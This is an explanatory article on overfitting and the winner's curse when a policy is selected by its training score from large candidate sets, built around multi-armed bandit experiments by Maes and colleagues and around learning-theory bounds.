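# Overfitting when selecting a policy from a large candidate set, and what regularisation and worst-case selection can do about it

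## Choosing a policy by its score on training problems

A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on what has happened so far, such as which treatment to give a patient, how to set a rolling mill, or which slot machine to play next. One common way to find a good policy is to score many candidates on a sample of training problems and keep the one with the best average. Engineers tune the settings of optimisation software this way, and some researchers now have language models write the candidates. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write short Python programs to control a steel rolling mill. Their 52 searches produced 730 programs, and a simulator scored each one on the same 8 operating scenarios.

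A candidate can score well because it is good or because it happens to suit the problems in the sample, and the score alone does not show which. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, warn that most current methods for discovering heuristics with LLMs score candidates on a fixed distribution of problems and so risk overfitting.

### Bandits, policies and regret

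The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting for studying the question. A gambler has T coins and faces K slot machines, or arms. Each coin buys one play. Each arm pays out at random from its own fixed probability distribution, which the gambler does not know. Playing an uncertain arm to learn about it leaves one fewer coin for the arm that looks best so far.

Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst (2012), in *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies*, who ran into overfitting in this very setting, give the standard definitions. The number of plays T is the horizon. The history is the list of arms played and rewards received up to now. A policy maps every possible history to the arm to play next. Its regret is the reward it gave up by not playing the best arm throughout:

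regret = T × (mean reward of the best arm) − (total reward collected)

Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, another pays 1 with probability 0.4, both otherwise pay nothing, and T is 100. A gambler who knew the probabilities would always play the better arm and collect 60 on average. A policy that plays the worse arm 15 times collects 85 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.4 = 57 on average, so its expected regret is 3. This equals the 15 plays on the worse arm multiplied by the 0.2 that each loses on average.

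A bandit with particular arm probabilities is one problem, and a policy that suits one problem may not suit another. For example, permanently abandoning an arm after its first failure does little harm if the best arm nearly always succeeds, but a great deal if even the best arm usually fails. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the larger example of medical treatment, where each patient is a separate problem because patients react differently to the same drug, and the policy has to work on new patients.

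### The search as an optimisation

Anyone who wants a single policy for many bandits has to specify which bandits matter, and how much. A problem distribution does this. One example is the distribution that draws the success probability of each of two arms uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy to look for is then the candidate with the lowest expected regret over that distribution. Usually nobody can compute this expectation, because it runs over infinitely many problems, so the search works with a sample:

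1. Draw N training problems P₁, …, P_N independently from the distribution.
2. Run each candidate policy π on each problem and record its regret R(π, Pᵢ).
3. Compute the candidate's mean regret, (1/N) × [R(π, P₁) + … + R(π, P_N)].
4. Return the candidate with the lowest mean.

This is average-regret selection; worst-case selection would use the largest regret instead of the mean. Ranking candidates by mean reward gives the same winner, because the best achievable total on each training problem is the same for every candidate. The steel-rolling search, which looked for the highest mean reward, therefore fits the scheme, except that its 8 scenarios were chosen by hand rather than drawn at random.

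The candidate set contains every policy the search could return. It may be one formula with a single adjustable number, all formulas up to some length, or every possible policy. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, point out that with a fixed horizon and finitely many possible rewards, even the set of all policies is finite. It is still enormous. For two arms that pay 0 or 1, a deterministic policy specifies one first choice, two second choices (one for each possible first reward), four third choices and so on. There are therefore 2⁷ = 128 distinct policies for three plays and 2¹⁰²³, a number with 308 digits, for ten.

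Any search evaluates only a small fraction of such a set. The policies it never runs still belong to the candidate set, because a different sample of training problems could have led the search to them.

### What carries over from supervised learning

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a predictor to labelled examples, and its users hope the predictor works on new ones. Tamar and colleagues treat policy search in the same way, as a case of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing whatever does best on the sample.

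| Supervised learning | Policy selection |
|---|---|
| Training example | Training problem |
| Hypothesis class (the predictors the algorithm could return) | Candidate set |
| Loss on one example | Regret on one problem |
| Training error | Mean regret over the N training problems |
| Test error | Mean regret on new problems from the same distribution |

Policies also have a generalisation gap, which is the difference between a policy's score on the training problems and its expected score on new problems from the same distribution. A policy with a mean regret of 1.6 on the training problems and an expected regret of 2.0 on new ones has a gap of 0.4. A small gap does not prove that a policy is good, as Kirk and colleagues stress, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on training and new problems. On the uniform two-armed bandits above, random play loses a sixth of a unit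 per play on average, or about 17 units over 100 plays, but its expected gap is zero.

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) matches the supervised example with an episode, meaning one complete run of a policy. It then has to account for the fact that changing the policy changes the distribution of episodes, since different actions lead to different situations. Supervised learning doesn't have this difficulty, because changing the predictor doesn't affect the distribution of examples. Treating the whole problem as the unit also avoids it, because the draw of N bandits does not depend on which policy will play them.

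A fixed predictor normally has one definite loss on a given example, whereas a policy's regret on a given problem varies from run to run. In the two-armed example, even the perfect policy, which plays the 0.6 arm all 100 times, collects a total reward with a standard deviation of 4.9, so its measured regret is below zero in a little under half of all runs. A simulator that knows the arm probabilities can reduce this noise by counting plays of the worse arm instead of rewards. Regret can still vary by luck, because a policy's first few plays may happen to favour the wrong arm.

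The other difference helps the searcher, because a simulator can often generate more problems on demand, whereas labelled examples are often scarce. However, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that researchers typically train on orders of magnitude fewer environments than there are examples in an ordinary supervised dataset. Sometimes no generator exists. Tamar and colleagues analyse the case in which the learner has N simulators and can run them without limit, but cannot get another.

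### Too few problems, too few runs, or the wrong problems

A policy's training score can be misleading for three separate reasons. The sample may contain too few problems to represent the distribution they come from. Each problem may have too few runs to average out luck. Future problems may also come from a different distribution, which is called distribution mismatch.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, give a formula that separates the effects of problems and runs. Let A be the variance of a policy's expected score from one problem to another, and W the average variance between runs on the same problem. With N problems and m runs on each, the variance of the policy's mean score is

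A/N + W/(N × m)

Extra runs on each problem increase m, which shrinks only the term with W. Suppose a policy's expected regret has a standard deviation of 2 across problems and 5 between runs, so that A is 4 and W is 25. One run on each of 100 problems gives a standard error of 0.54. A hundred runs on each problem reduce it to 0.21, and no number of further runs would bring it below 0.20. The same 10,000 runs spread over 10,000 different problems would reduce it to 0.05. This is why Birattari concluded in 2004 that a fixed number of runs is best used by running once on each of many problems. Liu and colleagues add that when the supply of problems is limited, it is optimal to spread the runs evenly over all of them. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to programs that repair software, with one run on each of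 20 variants of a task.

When no more problems are available, repeated runs still help, and they may help selection more than the formula suggests. A search compares candidates on the same problems, so a problem that adds ten units to every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when pairs of language models answered the same test questions, re-running the models typically added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points to be told apart if the analysis ignored that they had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question lowered the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

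The number of training problems needed varies widely. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports experiments with neural-network policies trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of computer-generated video games. The policies overfitted the small sets badly in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The steel-rolling search of 2026 used only 8 scenarios. Its best program beat a simple hand-written controller by 35% on those 8 and by 31% on a grid of 81 cases that the search had not used, although the 81 cases varied the same four quantities. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why the steel-rolling search needed so few problems.

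Neither more runs nor more problems from the wrong distribution reduce the mismatch between training and deployment. Wang, Zheng and colleagues show that the gap between training and deployment is at most the sum of an intrinsic error, which comes from finite sampling, and an external error, which comes from the change of distribution. Only the intrinsic error shrinks as the sample grows. The loss from mismatch can be bounded for Thompson sampling, a well-known bandit policy. This policy starts from an assumed problem distribution, repeatedly draws a guess about the arms from its current beliefs, and plays whichever arm is best under that guess. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that a wrong starting distribution lowers expected reward by at most about ε × T², up to logarithmic factors, where T is the horizon and ε is the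 largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and true distributions give to any event. The bound is reassuring for short horizons and small errors, but is not very informative for long horizons.

Siboni and colleagues ran their programs on 42 further scenarios outside the original ranges, and the best program never finished 5 of them. All 8 training scenarios had target thicknesses of at least 5 mm. When the target was 2 mm, the program rolled the slab down to 5.400015 mm, missed the condition for its finishing pass by a rounding error, and requested a reduction so small that the simulator ignored it. Because nothing had changed, the program repeated the request until the episode ended. The hand-written controller, which did worse on the training scenarios, failed on only 2 of the 42.

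Yet the shift changed the ranking of the candidates surprisingly little. Across a pool of 156 programs, the rank correlation between scores on the 81-case grid and on the 42 shifted cases was 0.94. It was 0.67 in the smaller pool of 18 that contained the best program.

### Two meanings of "overfitting"

People use the word "overfitting" for two different failures, a wrong score and a wrong ranking. Suppose policy A has a mean regret of 1.6 on the training problems and policy B has 1.9, so the search returns A. If their expected regrets on new problems are 2.0 and 2.3, the training score underestimated A's regret, but A was still the right choice. If they are 2.4 and 2.0, the search returned the worse policy.

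Only the second case meets the usual textbook definition of overfitting. In the lecture page *Overfitting*, a hypothesis overfits if some alternative has a higher error on the training data and a lower error on the whole distribution. For policies, this means selecting a candidate that does better on the training problems but worse on new ones than another available candidate. The winner's curse is a different problem, in which the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. A third problem is insufficient search, where some policy beats the winner on both training and new problems but the search never ran it.

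Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, made the same distinction for hyperparameters, the settings a user fixes before training a learning algorithm. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each dataset in steps to minimise an error estimate computed from those examples. The estimate fell throughout, but the true error, averaged over the datasets, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

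Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens with real data. They use "meta-overfitting" for the gap between the winner's measured and true error, and "overtuning" for the loss from ending up with a worse configuration than an earlier front-runner in the same search. Overtuning requires errors in the measured scores, but such errors often do no harm because the search uses the scores only to rank configurations. They re-analysed several large collections of published tuning runs, excluding runs in which tuning had barely improved the true error at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the winning configuration was worse on new data than the first one tried.

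## The bandit experiments that reported the problem

Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, in *Learning to Play K-Armed Bandit Problems* (2012), looked for a policy that would play two-armed bandits well over a known number of plays. They drew 100 bandits at random, searched a large set of policies for the one with the lowest mean regret on those 100, and tested it on 10,000 new bandits. It beat every published policy they compared it with. But they warned in their conclusion that something like overfitting could occur if the candidate set was too large, and suggested investigating regularisation. They repeated the warning in the extended version, *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies*, which added a second candidate set made of short formulas.

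### Weighted sums and short formulas

Every candidate in both sets is an index policy. It plays each arm once. From then on it computes a number for each arm, the index, and plays the arm with the highest one, breaking ties at random. The index can depend on four quantities: the number of plays so far (t), the number of times the policy has played this arm (n), and the mean (r) and standard deviation (s) of the rewards this arm has paid. The best-known example is UCB1, a policy from 2002, whose index is

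r + √(C × ln t / n)

where C is usually 2. The first term favours arms that have paid well, and the second is a bonus for arms that the policy has rarely played. Suppose that after 100 plays arm A has paid 0.6 on average over 80 plays and arm B has paid 0.4 over 20. With C = 2 the indices are 0.94 and 1.08, so UCB1 plays B to learn more about it. With C = 0.17 they are 0.70 and 0.60, and it plays A.

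The first candidate set, which Maes and colleagues call POWER-1, generalises this index. It uses products of four variables, √(ln t), 1/√n, r and s. Each variable is either included in a product or left out, which gives 2⁴ = 16 products, counting the empty product 1. The index is a weighted sum of the 16, so choosing a policy means choosing 16 weights. UCB1 is the member that gives weight 1 to r, weight √C to the product of √(ln t) and 1/√n, and weight 0 to everything else. POWER-2 also allows the square of each variable, which makes 3⁴ = 81 products and 81 weights. Every POWER-1 policy is also a POWER-2 policy, with weight 0 on the 65 extra products. Both classes have slightly less freedom than their number of weights suggests, because a product such as √(ln t) is the same for every arm, so its weight never affects which arm has the highest index.

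The second set contains formulas built from the same four quantities, the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and eleven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum, maximum, square root, logarithm, absolute value, change of sign and inverse. Maes and colleagues allowed at most seven symbols per formula, which gives about 33.5 million formulas. The set includes UCB1 with C = 1, which has seven symbols, but not UCB1 with C = 2, which needs nine.

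Many formulas lead to the same policy. For example, r, r × 2 and √r all rank the arms in the same order. To remove such duplicates, Maes and colleagues drew 1,024 random combinations of the four quantities and treated two formulas as equivalent if they put all 1,024 in the same order. They discarded about 9.5 million formulas as invalid, for reasons such as division by zero, and kept the shortest formula from each group of equivalents. This left 99,020 policies, about one for every 240 valid formulas. The true number of distinct policies is probably lower. For example, r and r + t always choose the same arm, since t is the same for both arms at any moment, but they count as two policies because they order random combinations with different values of t differently.

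### How the two searches worked

For the weighted sums, Maes and colleagues used an estimation-of-distribution algorithm, which repeatedly draws random candidates and shifts the draw towards the ones that score well:

1. Give each weight its own normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 128 policies from these distributions for POWER-1, or 648 for POWER-2.
3. Run each policy 100 times on each of the 100 training problems and record its mean regret.
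4. Keep the best quarter, and reset each weight's distribution to the mean and variance of that weight among the policies kept.
5. Go back to step 2 until there have been 100 rounds, then return the policy with the lowest mean regret seen in any round.

The search therefore tests 12,800 policies from POWER-1 or 64,800 from POWER-2 on the same 100 problems. On ten processor cores, learning a POWER-1 policy took one hour for a horizon of T = 100 and ten hours for T = 1,000.

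The search among formulas is itself a bandit algorithm. Each of the 99,020 formulas is an arm, and playing an arm means running its formula once on one training problem. The reward is the negative of the regret. The search uses UCB1-Tuned to choose which formula to run next, a variant of UCB1 that gives a smaller bonus to arms whose rewards vary little. After 10 million runs, the search returns the formula with the highest mean reward.

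This saves a great deal of computation because most of the formulas are bad and can be rejected after a few runs. Ten million runs average only 101 per formula. Giving every formula the 10,000 runs that each POWER policy received would have taken 990 million runs. The search took 22 minutes on a single core for T = 100.

Promising formulas get many more runs than average, but always on the same 100 training problems. Each formula's runs cycle through these problems in a fixed order, so later runs repeat earlier problems. Some of the 99,020 policies will suit those problems by chance, and more runs on the same problems don't reveal which ones.

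### Results on new problems

Both arms of every training problem give a reward of either 1 or 0, with success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The 10,000 test problems come from the same distribution. The table gives mean regret on the test problems, with 100 runs on each, for policies trained and tested at the same horizon.

| Policy | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
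| UCB1 with C = 2 | 1.07 | 5.57 | 20.1 |
| UCB1-Tuned | 0.75 | 2.28 | 5.43 |
| UCB1 with C chosen on the training problems | 0.74 | 2.05 | 4.91 |
| Best formula | 0.72 | 1.85 | 4.16 |
| POWER-1 (16 weights) | 0.72 | 1.84 | 4.04 |
| POWER-2 (81 weights) | 0.72 | 1.82 | 3.95 |

Most of the improvement came from tuning a single parameter, C. At T = 100, reducing C from 2 to 0.17 lowered UCB1's regret from 5.57 to 2.05. Moving to 16 weights lowered it by a further 0.21, and moving to 81 lowered it by only another 0.02.

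The larger numeric class was therefore slightly better at T = 100 and T = 1,000 and no worse at T = 10. If 81 weights had been enough to cause serious overfitting with 100 training problems, POWER-2 should have done worse than POWER-1. But this comparison is weak evidence, because Maes and colleagues give no standard errors. They also report only one learned policy per class and horizon, so another draw of 100 training problems might have reversed the order. The conference paper lists the regret of tuned UCB1 at T = 100 as 2.05 in one table and 2.06 in another, which suggests that a difference of 0.02 is close to the precision of the measurements.

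Maes and colleagues plotted training and test regret for POWER-1 over the 100 rounds of the search, at T = 100 and T = 1,000, and found a generalisation gap, with the learned policy doing slightly better on the training problems than on new ones. They call this a common phenomenon in machine learning and say that more training problems would reduce it. The test regret was nevertheless well below that of UCB1-Tuned. At T = 100, it was already lower after the first round, when the search had only picked the best of 128 random policies.

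The gap alone does not show that the search chose the wrong policy. A test regret that rose while the training regret kept falling would be evidence of that. The true error rose in this way in Cawley and Talbot's experiment, but Maes and colleagues mention no such rise.

Their results do contain one likely case of a wrong choice, in the smallest candidate set, UCB1 with its single constant C. Training at T = 1,000 selected C = 0.187, which had a regret of 4.91 on new problems at that horizon. Training at T = 100 selected C = 0.173, which had a lower regret of 4.84 at T = 1,000. Since the search at T = 1,000 had tried 4,000 values of C, it probably selected 0.187 because that value did better on the 100 training problems. The wrong choice raised regret by only about 1.5%, and some of that may be measurement noise.

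### Longer games and different rewards

Training at the wrong horizon caused a much larger loss. The POWER-1 policy trained at T = 10 had a regret of 14.0 when it played 1,000 times, against 4.04 for the one trained at T = 1,000. UCB1-Tuned, which needs no training, had a regret of only 5.43.

The best formula for T = 10, √n × (r − 1/2), shows why. It scored 14.7 at T = 1,000. Suppose the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the better arm fails on its first play, which happens one time in ten. Its index is then −0.5. The worse arm has a positive index as long as it has given a reward on more than half of its plays, so the policy may never try the better arm again. Each play of the worse arm loses 0.3 of expected reward, which adds up to at most 2.7 over ten plays but nearly 300 over a thousand. The best formula for T = 1,000, r + 3/(n + 2), gives the better arm an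 index of 1 after the same failure, so the policy soon returns to it.

POWER-2 did worse than POWER-1 in all three cases where the test horizon was longer than the training horizon. For instance, the POWER-2 policy trained at T = 10 scored 15.7 at T = 1,000. POWER-2 did better in all three cases where the test horizon was shorter. This is distribution mismatch rather than overfitting. The extra weights seem to have helped the policy exploit the horizon it trained on, which is a drawback only if the game lasts longer.

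Changing the kind of reward did less damage. Maes and colleagues also tested the policies on 10,000 bandits whose rewards were drawn from normal distributions cut off at 0 and 1. At T = 100, POWER-1 and POWER-2 had regrets of 5.13 and 5.03. Tuned UCB1 had 6.06, and the best of the other published policies had 5.30. That policy was a tuned version of UCB-V, a variant of UCB1 whose bonus depends on how much an arm's rewards vary.

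At T = 1,000, tuned UCB-V (27.5) beat POWER-1 (28.2) but not POWER-2 (27.3). The two best formulas beat all three, at 26.4 and 26.1, although both had been slightly worse than either POWER policy on the original bandits. One would expect this reversal if simpler policies depend less on the details of the training distribution, but it appeared only at the longest horizon. At T = 100, POWER-2 stayed ahead of both formulas.

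### What the authors claimed

Maes and colleagues give the warning in a single sentence, writing that they "found out" that problems similar to overfitting in supervised learning "could occur when considering a too large set" of candidate policies. "Found out" suggests that they saw it happen, but "could occur" leaves that open. In neither version of the paper do they report which set was too large, how many training problems they had used or how much worse the chosen policy was, and neither version has a table or graph of test regret against set size.

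The warning must originally have been about weighted sums rather than the 33.5 million formulas, because the same sentence already appears in the conference paper, which contains no formulas. Perhaps Maes and colleagues had tried a class with more than 81 weights (allowing cubes as well would give 256), but they report no such experiment.

Following this warning, they first propose studying whether regularisation could be combined with their method, but they don't say what form it should take. Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst had been more specific a year earlier in *Automatic discovery of ranking formulas for playing with multi-armed bandits* (2011), where they noted that adding a complexity penalty to a formula's score could help avoid overfitting. They considered this unnecessary there because they searched only small formulas. Limiting the length of formulas is itself a form of regularisation,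 though a limit of seven symbols still left 99,020 policies in the later search. All six formulas reported in the extended paper, two for each horizon, use the full seven symbols. But the number of possible formulas grows steeply with length, so this is only weak evidence that a higher limit would have changed the winners.

Maes and colleagues don't link the second proposal, choosing the policy with the smallest maximal regret, to overfitting in any of these papers. Both 2012 versions raise it after noting that UCB1 and several of its relatives have proven bounds on their expected regret when T is very large, whereas the learned policies have none. They suggest that better bounds "could perhaps be obtained" by selecting for the smallest maximal expected regret instead of the best average. Read literally, this takes the maximum over the set of candidate policies, which makes little sense,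 but the 2011 paper makes clear that they mean the worst regret over a set of problems.

That earlier paper also gives a more practical reason for the idea. In 2011 Maes and colleagues searched for formulas on 12 fixed bandits with known arms, and tuned any constants in each formula to those bandits. The best formula was n × (r − C). On a bandit whose arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, its regret over 1,000 plays was 1.1, compared with 4.3 for UCB1 with an optimised constant. But the best value of C always lay between the mean rewards of the best and second-best arms, so choosing C well requires knowing about the bandit in advance.

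A constant C chosen on a single bandit can overfit to it and perform badly on another. With C = 0.75 and arms that pay 0.9 and 0.6, the better arm's index tends to rise with every play and the worse arm's to fall, so the policy soon settles on the better arm. If the arms pay 0.55 and 0.45 instead, both indices fall, and the policy keeps switching between the arms, which keeps their indices level. It plays the better arm about 600 times and the worse arm about 400, for a regret of about 40. The same formula had a regret of 5.7 with a constant tuned to this bandit.

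Another formula, r + C/n, performed less well with its best constant but was much less sensitive to the choice of constant. With C = 3.5 it beat the optimised UCB1 on all 12 bandits. Maes and colleagues observed that the formulas with the best optimised scores were also the ones that had no single constant that worked on every problem. They therefore suggested scoring a policy by its worst regret over the set of problems, so that the search would find policies with satisfactory results on all of them.

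The 2012 experiments also suggest that a policy with a good average can still do poorly on some problems. POWER-2 had the lowest mean regret at T = 100 and beat UCB1-Tuned on 84.6% of the test problems, but it did no better on the rest. Maes and colleagues did not test whether a worst-case search would change this.

### Set size in the group's other experiments

The group came closest to measuring the effect of set size in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas* (2012). Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues searched for formulas for six control tasks, including balancing a bicycle, driving a car up a hill and scheduling HIV drugs. For each task, they ran the search with a limit of five symbols and again with six, both with and without letting the formula use a simulated preview of each action's result. This gives 12 comparisons between a smaller set and a larger one that contains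 it. The larger set gave a better result in eight, the same result in three and a worse result in one.

The exception was the HIV task without previews, where the number of distinct policies grew from 5,033 to 40,172 and the score fell by 0.3%. The better formula was still in the larger set, but the search did not choose it. The drop is not necessarily overfitting to a sample. The search started its runs from a range of patient states, and the chosen formula may have been better over that range, but the final evaluation used only one state.

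The other 11 comparisons also provide little evidence about overfitting. Each task has a single set of dynamics, used in both the search and the evaluation, so the policies were never tested on new problems. The searches with six symbols also had ten times as many runs.

Maes, Lupien St-Pierre and Ernst (2012), in *Monte Carlo Search Algorithm Discovery for One Player Games*, applied the method to algorithms that solve puzzles by random trial. They warned of overfitting and tested the algorithms they selected on 10,000 new problems. For Sudoku on a 16 × 16 grid, they searched 3,155 candidates and kept the ten with the best training scores. On new grids, the candidate ranked eighth in training came first, filling 198.9 cells on average, while the training winner filled 198.6.

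That choice is wrong but almost harmless. When they repeated the search with different random seeds, they got different top tens, and concluded that the set contained a huge number of algorithms that performed nearly equally well. A search through such a set will often miss the best candidate, but the one it selects will be nearly as good. The loss from a wrong choice depends on how far apart the leading candidates are, as well as on how many there are.

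The group also applied the formula search to problems in which each action changes the situation the player faces next. Castronovo, Maes and colleagues (2012) reported promising results against two standard methods in *Learning exploration/exploitation strategies for single trajectory reinforcement learning*. In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) ran the search on five nested sets, with 12, 43, 226, 1,210 and 7,407 formulas, and with budgets of 50 to 1,000,000 runs. They tested the results on newly drawn problems, which is almost exactly the experiment needed to follow up the 2012 warning. However, their tables list only the best-scoring formula for each task, not how well each set did. The winning formulas had at most four symbols, although the largest set allowed six, but a search of the largest set could also have found them because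 the sets are nested.

Castronovo and colleagues also tried searching under a wrong problem distribution. The formula search was among the best methods on all three of their tasks when the assumed distribution was correct. With the wrong distribution, it beat all seven other methods on two tasks and was among the best on the third, although most methods, including its competitors, scored lower than before. On a grid-crossing task, the formula search's score dropped from 7.03 to 1.09, while the next best method under the wrong distribution scored 0.63.

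The later Sudoku search and 2015 experiments tested each candidate on a new problem in every run instead of cycling through a fixed 100, so extra runs also reduced the error that comes from the choice of problems. This change bears directly on overfitting, although the group did not present it as a remedy. The original search could also have used new problems, since a simulator can generate two-armed bandits without limit.

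## Why the best score in a large set is inflated

Each of the 99,020 formulas in the bandit search had a score equal to its expected regret on new problems plus an error. The error averages zero over possible samples of training problems for a formula picked in advance, but it tends to make the formula with the lowest score look better than it is, because picking the lowest score selects for luck as well as quality.

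This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from bidding. When several builders estimate the cost of the same job, the lowest bid tends to come from one who underestimated it, and that builder then loses money on the contract.

### Equally good candidates

The effect is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. In examples that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the options all have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. With three options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. The excess is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

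Suppose ten policies all have an expected regret of 2.0 and each score has a standard error of 0.2. The lowest score will be about 1.69 on average, but the policy that received it will still have a mean regret of 2.0 on new problems, so its apparent advantage is entirely noise. Choosing it does no harm here, since no other policy was better. Andrew Gelman likewise writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in an over-optimistic estimate and not in a bad decision.

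The best score is inflated even when the candidates are not equally good. Ben-Haim gives a short proof, restated here in terms of regret. Let W be the candidate with the lowest score and B the candidate with the lowest expected regret.

1. W's score is no higher than B's score, because W won.
2. B's expected regret is no higher than W's, because B is the best candidate.
3. Therefore W's score minus W's expected regret is no higher than B's score minus B's expected regret.
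4. B is the same candidate whatever the sample, so its error averages zero. W's error must therefore average zero or less.

On average, the winning score is at least as good as the true performance of the best policy in the whole set, even if the search picked a different policy. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this optimistic bias from Jensen's inequality and notes its relation to overfitting in machine learning.

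The inflation shrinks as the options differ more in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their example has three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard error, the average inflation is 0.54 standard errors and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard errors, the inflation falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

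### How the inflation grows with the number of candidates

With M candidates whose errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the expected size of the most favourable error is at most

σ × √(2 ln M)

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes the standard proof. Write e₁, …, e_M for the errors, counted as positive when they flatter the candidate, and let λ be any positive number.

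1. The exponential of λ times the largest error is one of the M exponentials exp(λe₁), …, exp(λe_M), so it is no larger than their sum.
2. For a normal error, the average of exp(λe) is exp(λ²σ²/2). The sum therefore averages at most M × exp(λ²σ²/2).
3. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is no larger than the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms, the expected largest error is at most (ln M)/λ + λσ²/2.
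4. This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln M)/σ, which gives σ√(2 ln M).

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error in the set, so the bound also holds when the candidates differ in quality. The errors don't have to be independent, but if they are, the bound is fairly close, as *On the Role of Channel Capacity in Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) remarks.

The table compares the bound with the actual average for independent errors. The last column is an illustration that assumes 100 training problems and a standard deviation of 2 in each policy's regret across problems, which gives a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. Maes and colleagues did not publish this standard deviation.

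| Candidates (M) | Average largest error, in standard errors | Bound √(2 ln M) | Largest possible average inflation of the winner's score, in units of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| 99,020 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.96 |

An inflation of 0.96 would be serious when the leading policies have regrets near 2. At a horizon of 100 plays, the best formula and the tuned version of UCB1 differed by only 0.20 on new problems. But most of the inflation appears with a much smaller set. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 adds 0.31, and going from 1,000 to 99,000 adds 0.22.

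Adding training problems reduces the inflation faster than adding candidates increases it. Quadrupling the number of problems halves the standard error and therefore the bound. Squaring the number of candidates, say from 1,000 to a million, multiplies the bound by only √2, and doubling the number of training problems would cancel that increase.

The illustration probably overstates the inflation in a real policy search, because the candidates are all scored on the same problems. A bandit whose arms are hard to tell apart raises nearly every candidate's regret, so the errors in their scores are partly shared. Smith and Winkler show the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors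 always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half of the time, and the average inflation is zero.

*The graph alignment problem* (2024) gives the general rule for a large number M of candidates. If every error has variance v and every pair of errors has covariance c, the largest error grows like √(2(v − c) ln M), so only the variance that candidates do not share adds to the inflation. If three quarters of the variance in the example were shared, the inflation would fall from 0.96 to 0.48.

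### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The calculation so far concerns an average and assumes normal errors. The finite-class bound, a classical result from learning theory, does not require normal errors. It limits how wrong any score in the set can be, with a stated probability, as long as the training problems are independent draws and regret has a known range.

For a bandit whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, take regret to be the average reward lost by playing worse arms, which lies between 0 and T. Hoeffding's inequality states that the mean regret of one fixed policy over N problems differs from its expected regret by ε or more with probability at most

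2 × exp(−2Nε²/T²)

The search might return any of M policies, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. The probability that any of the M scores is wrong by ε or more is therefore at most 2M × exp(−2Nε²/T²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

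ε = T × √(ln(2M/δ) / (2N))

For the formula search, M = 99,020, T = 100 and N = 100. With 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and

ε = 100 × √(ln(3,960,800)/200) = 100 × √(15.19/200) ≈ 27.6

The guarantee is useless here. The best policies have regrets near 2, and random play has a regret of only about 17 over 100 plays, so with an error of 27.6 the winner could be worse than random.

The bound of 27.6 is so large mainly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the regret. It must therefore also hold for a policy whose regret is 0 on half of the problems and 100 on the other half, which would have a standard deviation of 50. With normal errors and the assumed standard deviation of 2, the same calculation gives 1.1. The size of the set matters much less, since the bound is still 13.6 for a single policy fixed in advance (M = 1).

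Overlap between candidates also makes the bound loose. The union bound adds the M failure probabilities as if no sample could be misleading about two policies at once, but similar formulas tend to get inflated scores on the same bandits. Some of the 99,020 formulas play identically. Removing these duplicates would not tighten the bound much, because M enters it only through its logarithm. Cutting the set to 10,000 formulas would lower the bound from 27.6 to 25.4.

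The bound also covers errors that could not affect the choice. A policy that loses 17 units on average has no realistic chance of beating one that loses 2 when the standard error is 0.2, or even several times that. Only candidates close to the best can be selected by luck, and the bound doesn't account for how many of the others are much worse, which is most of the set.
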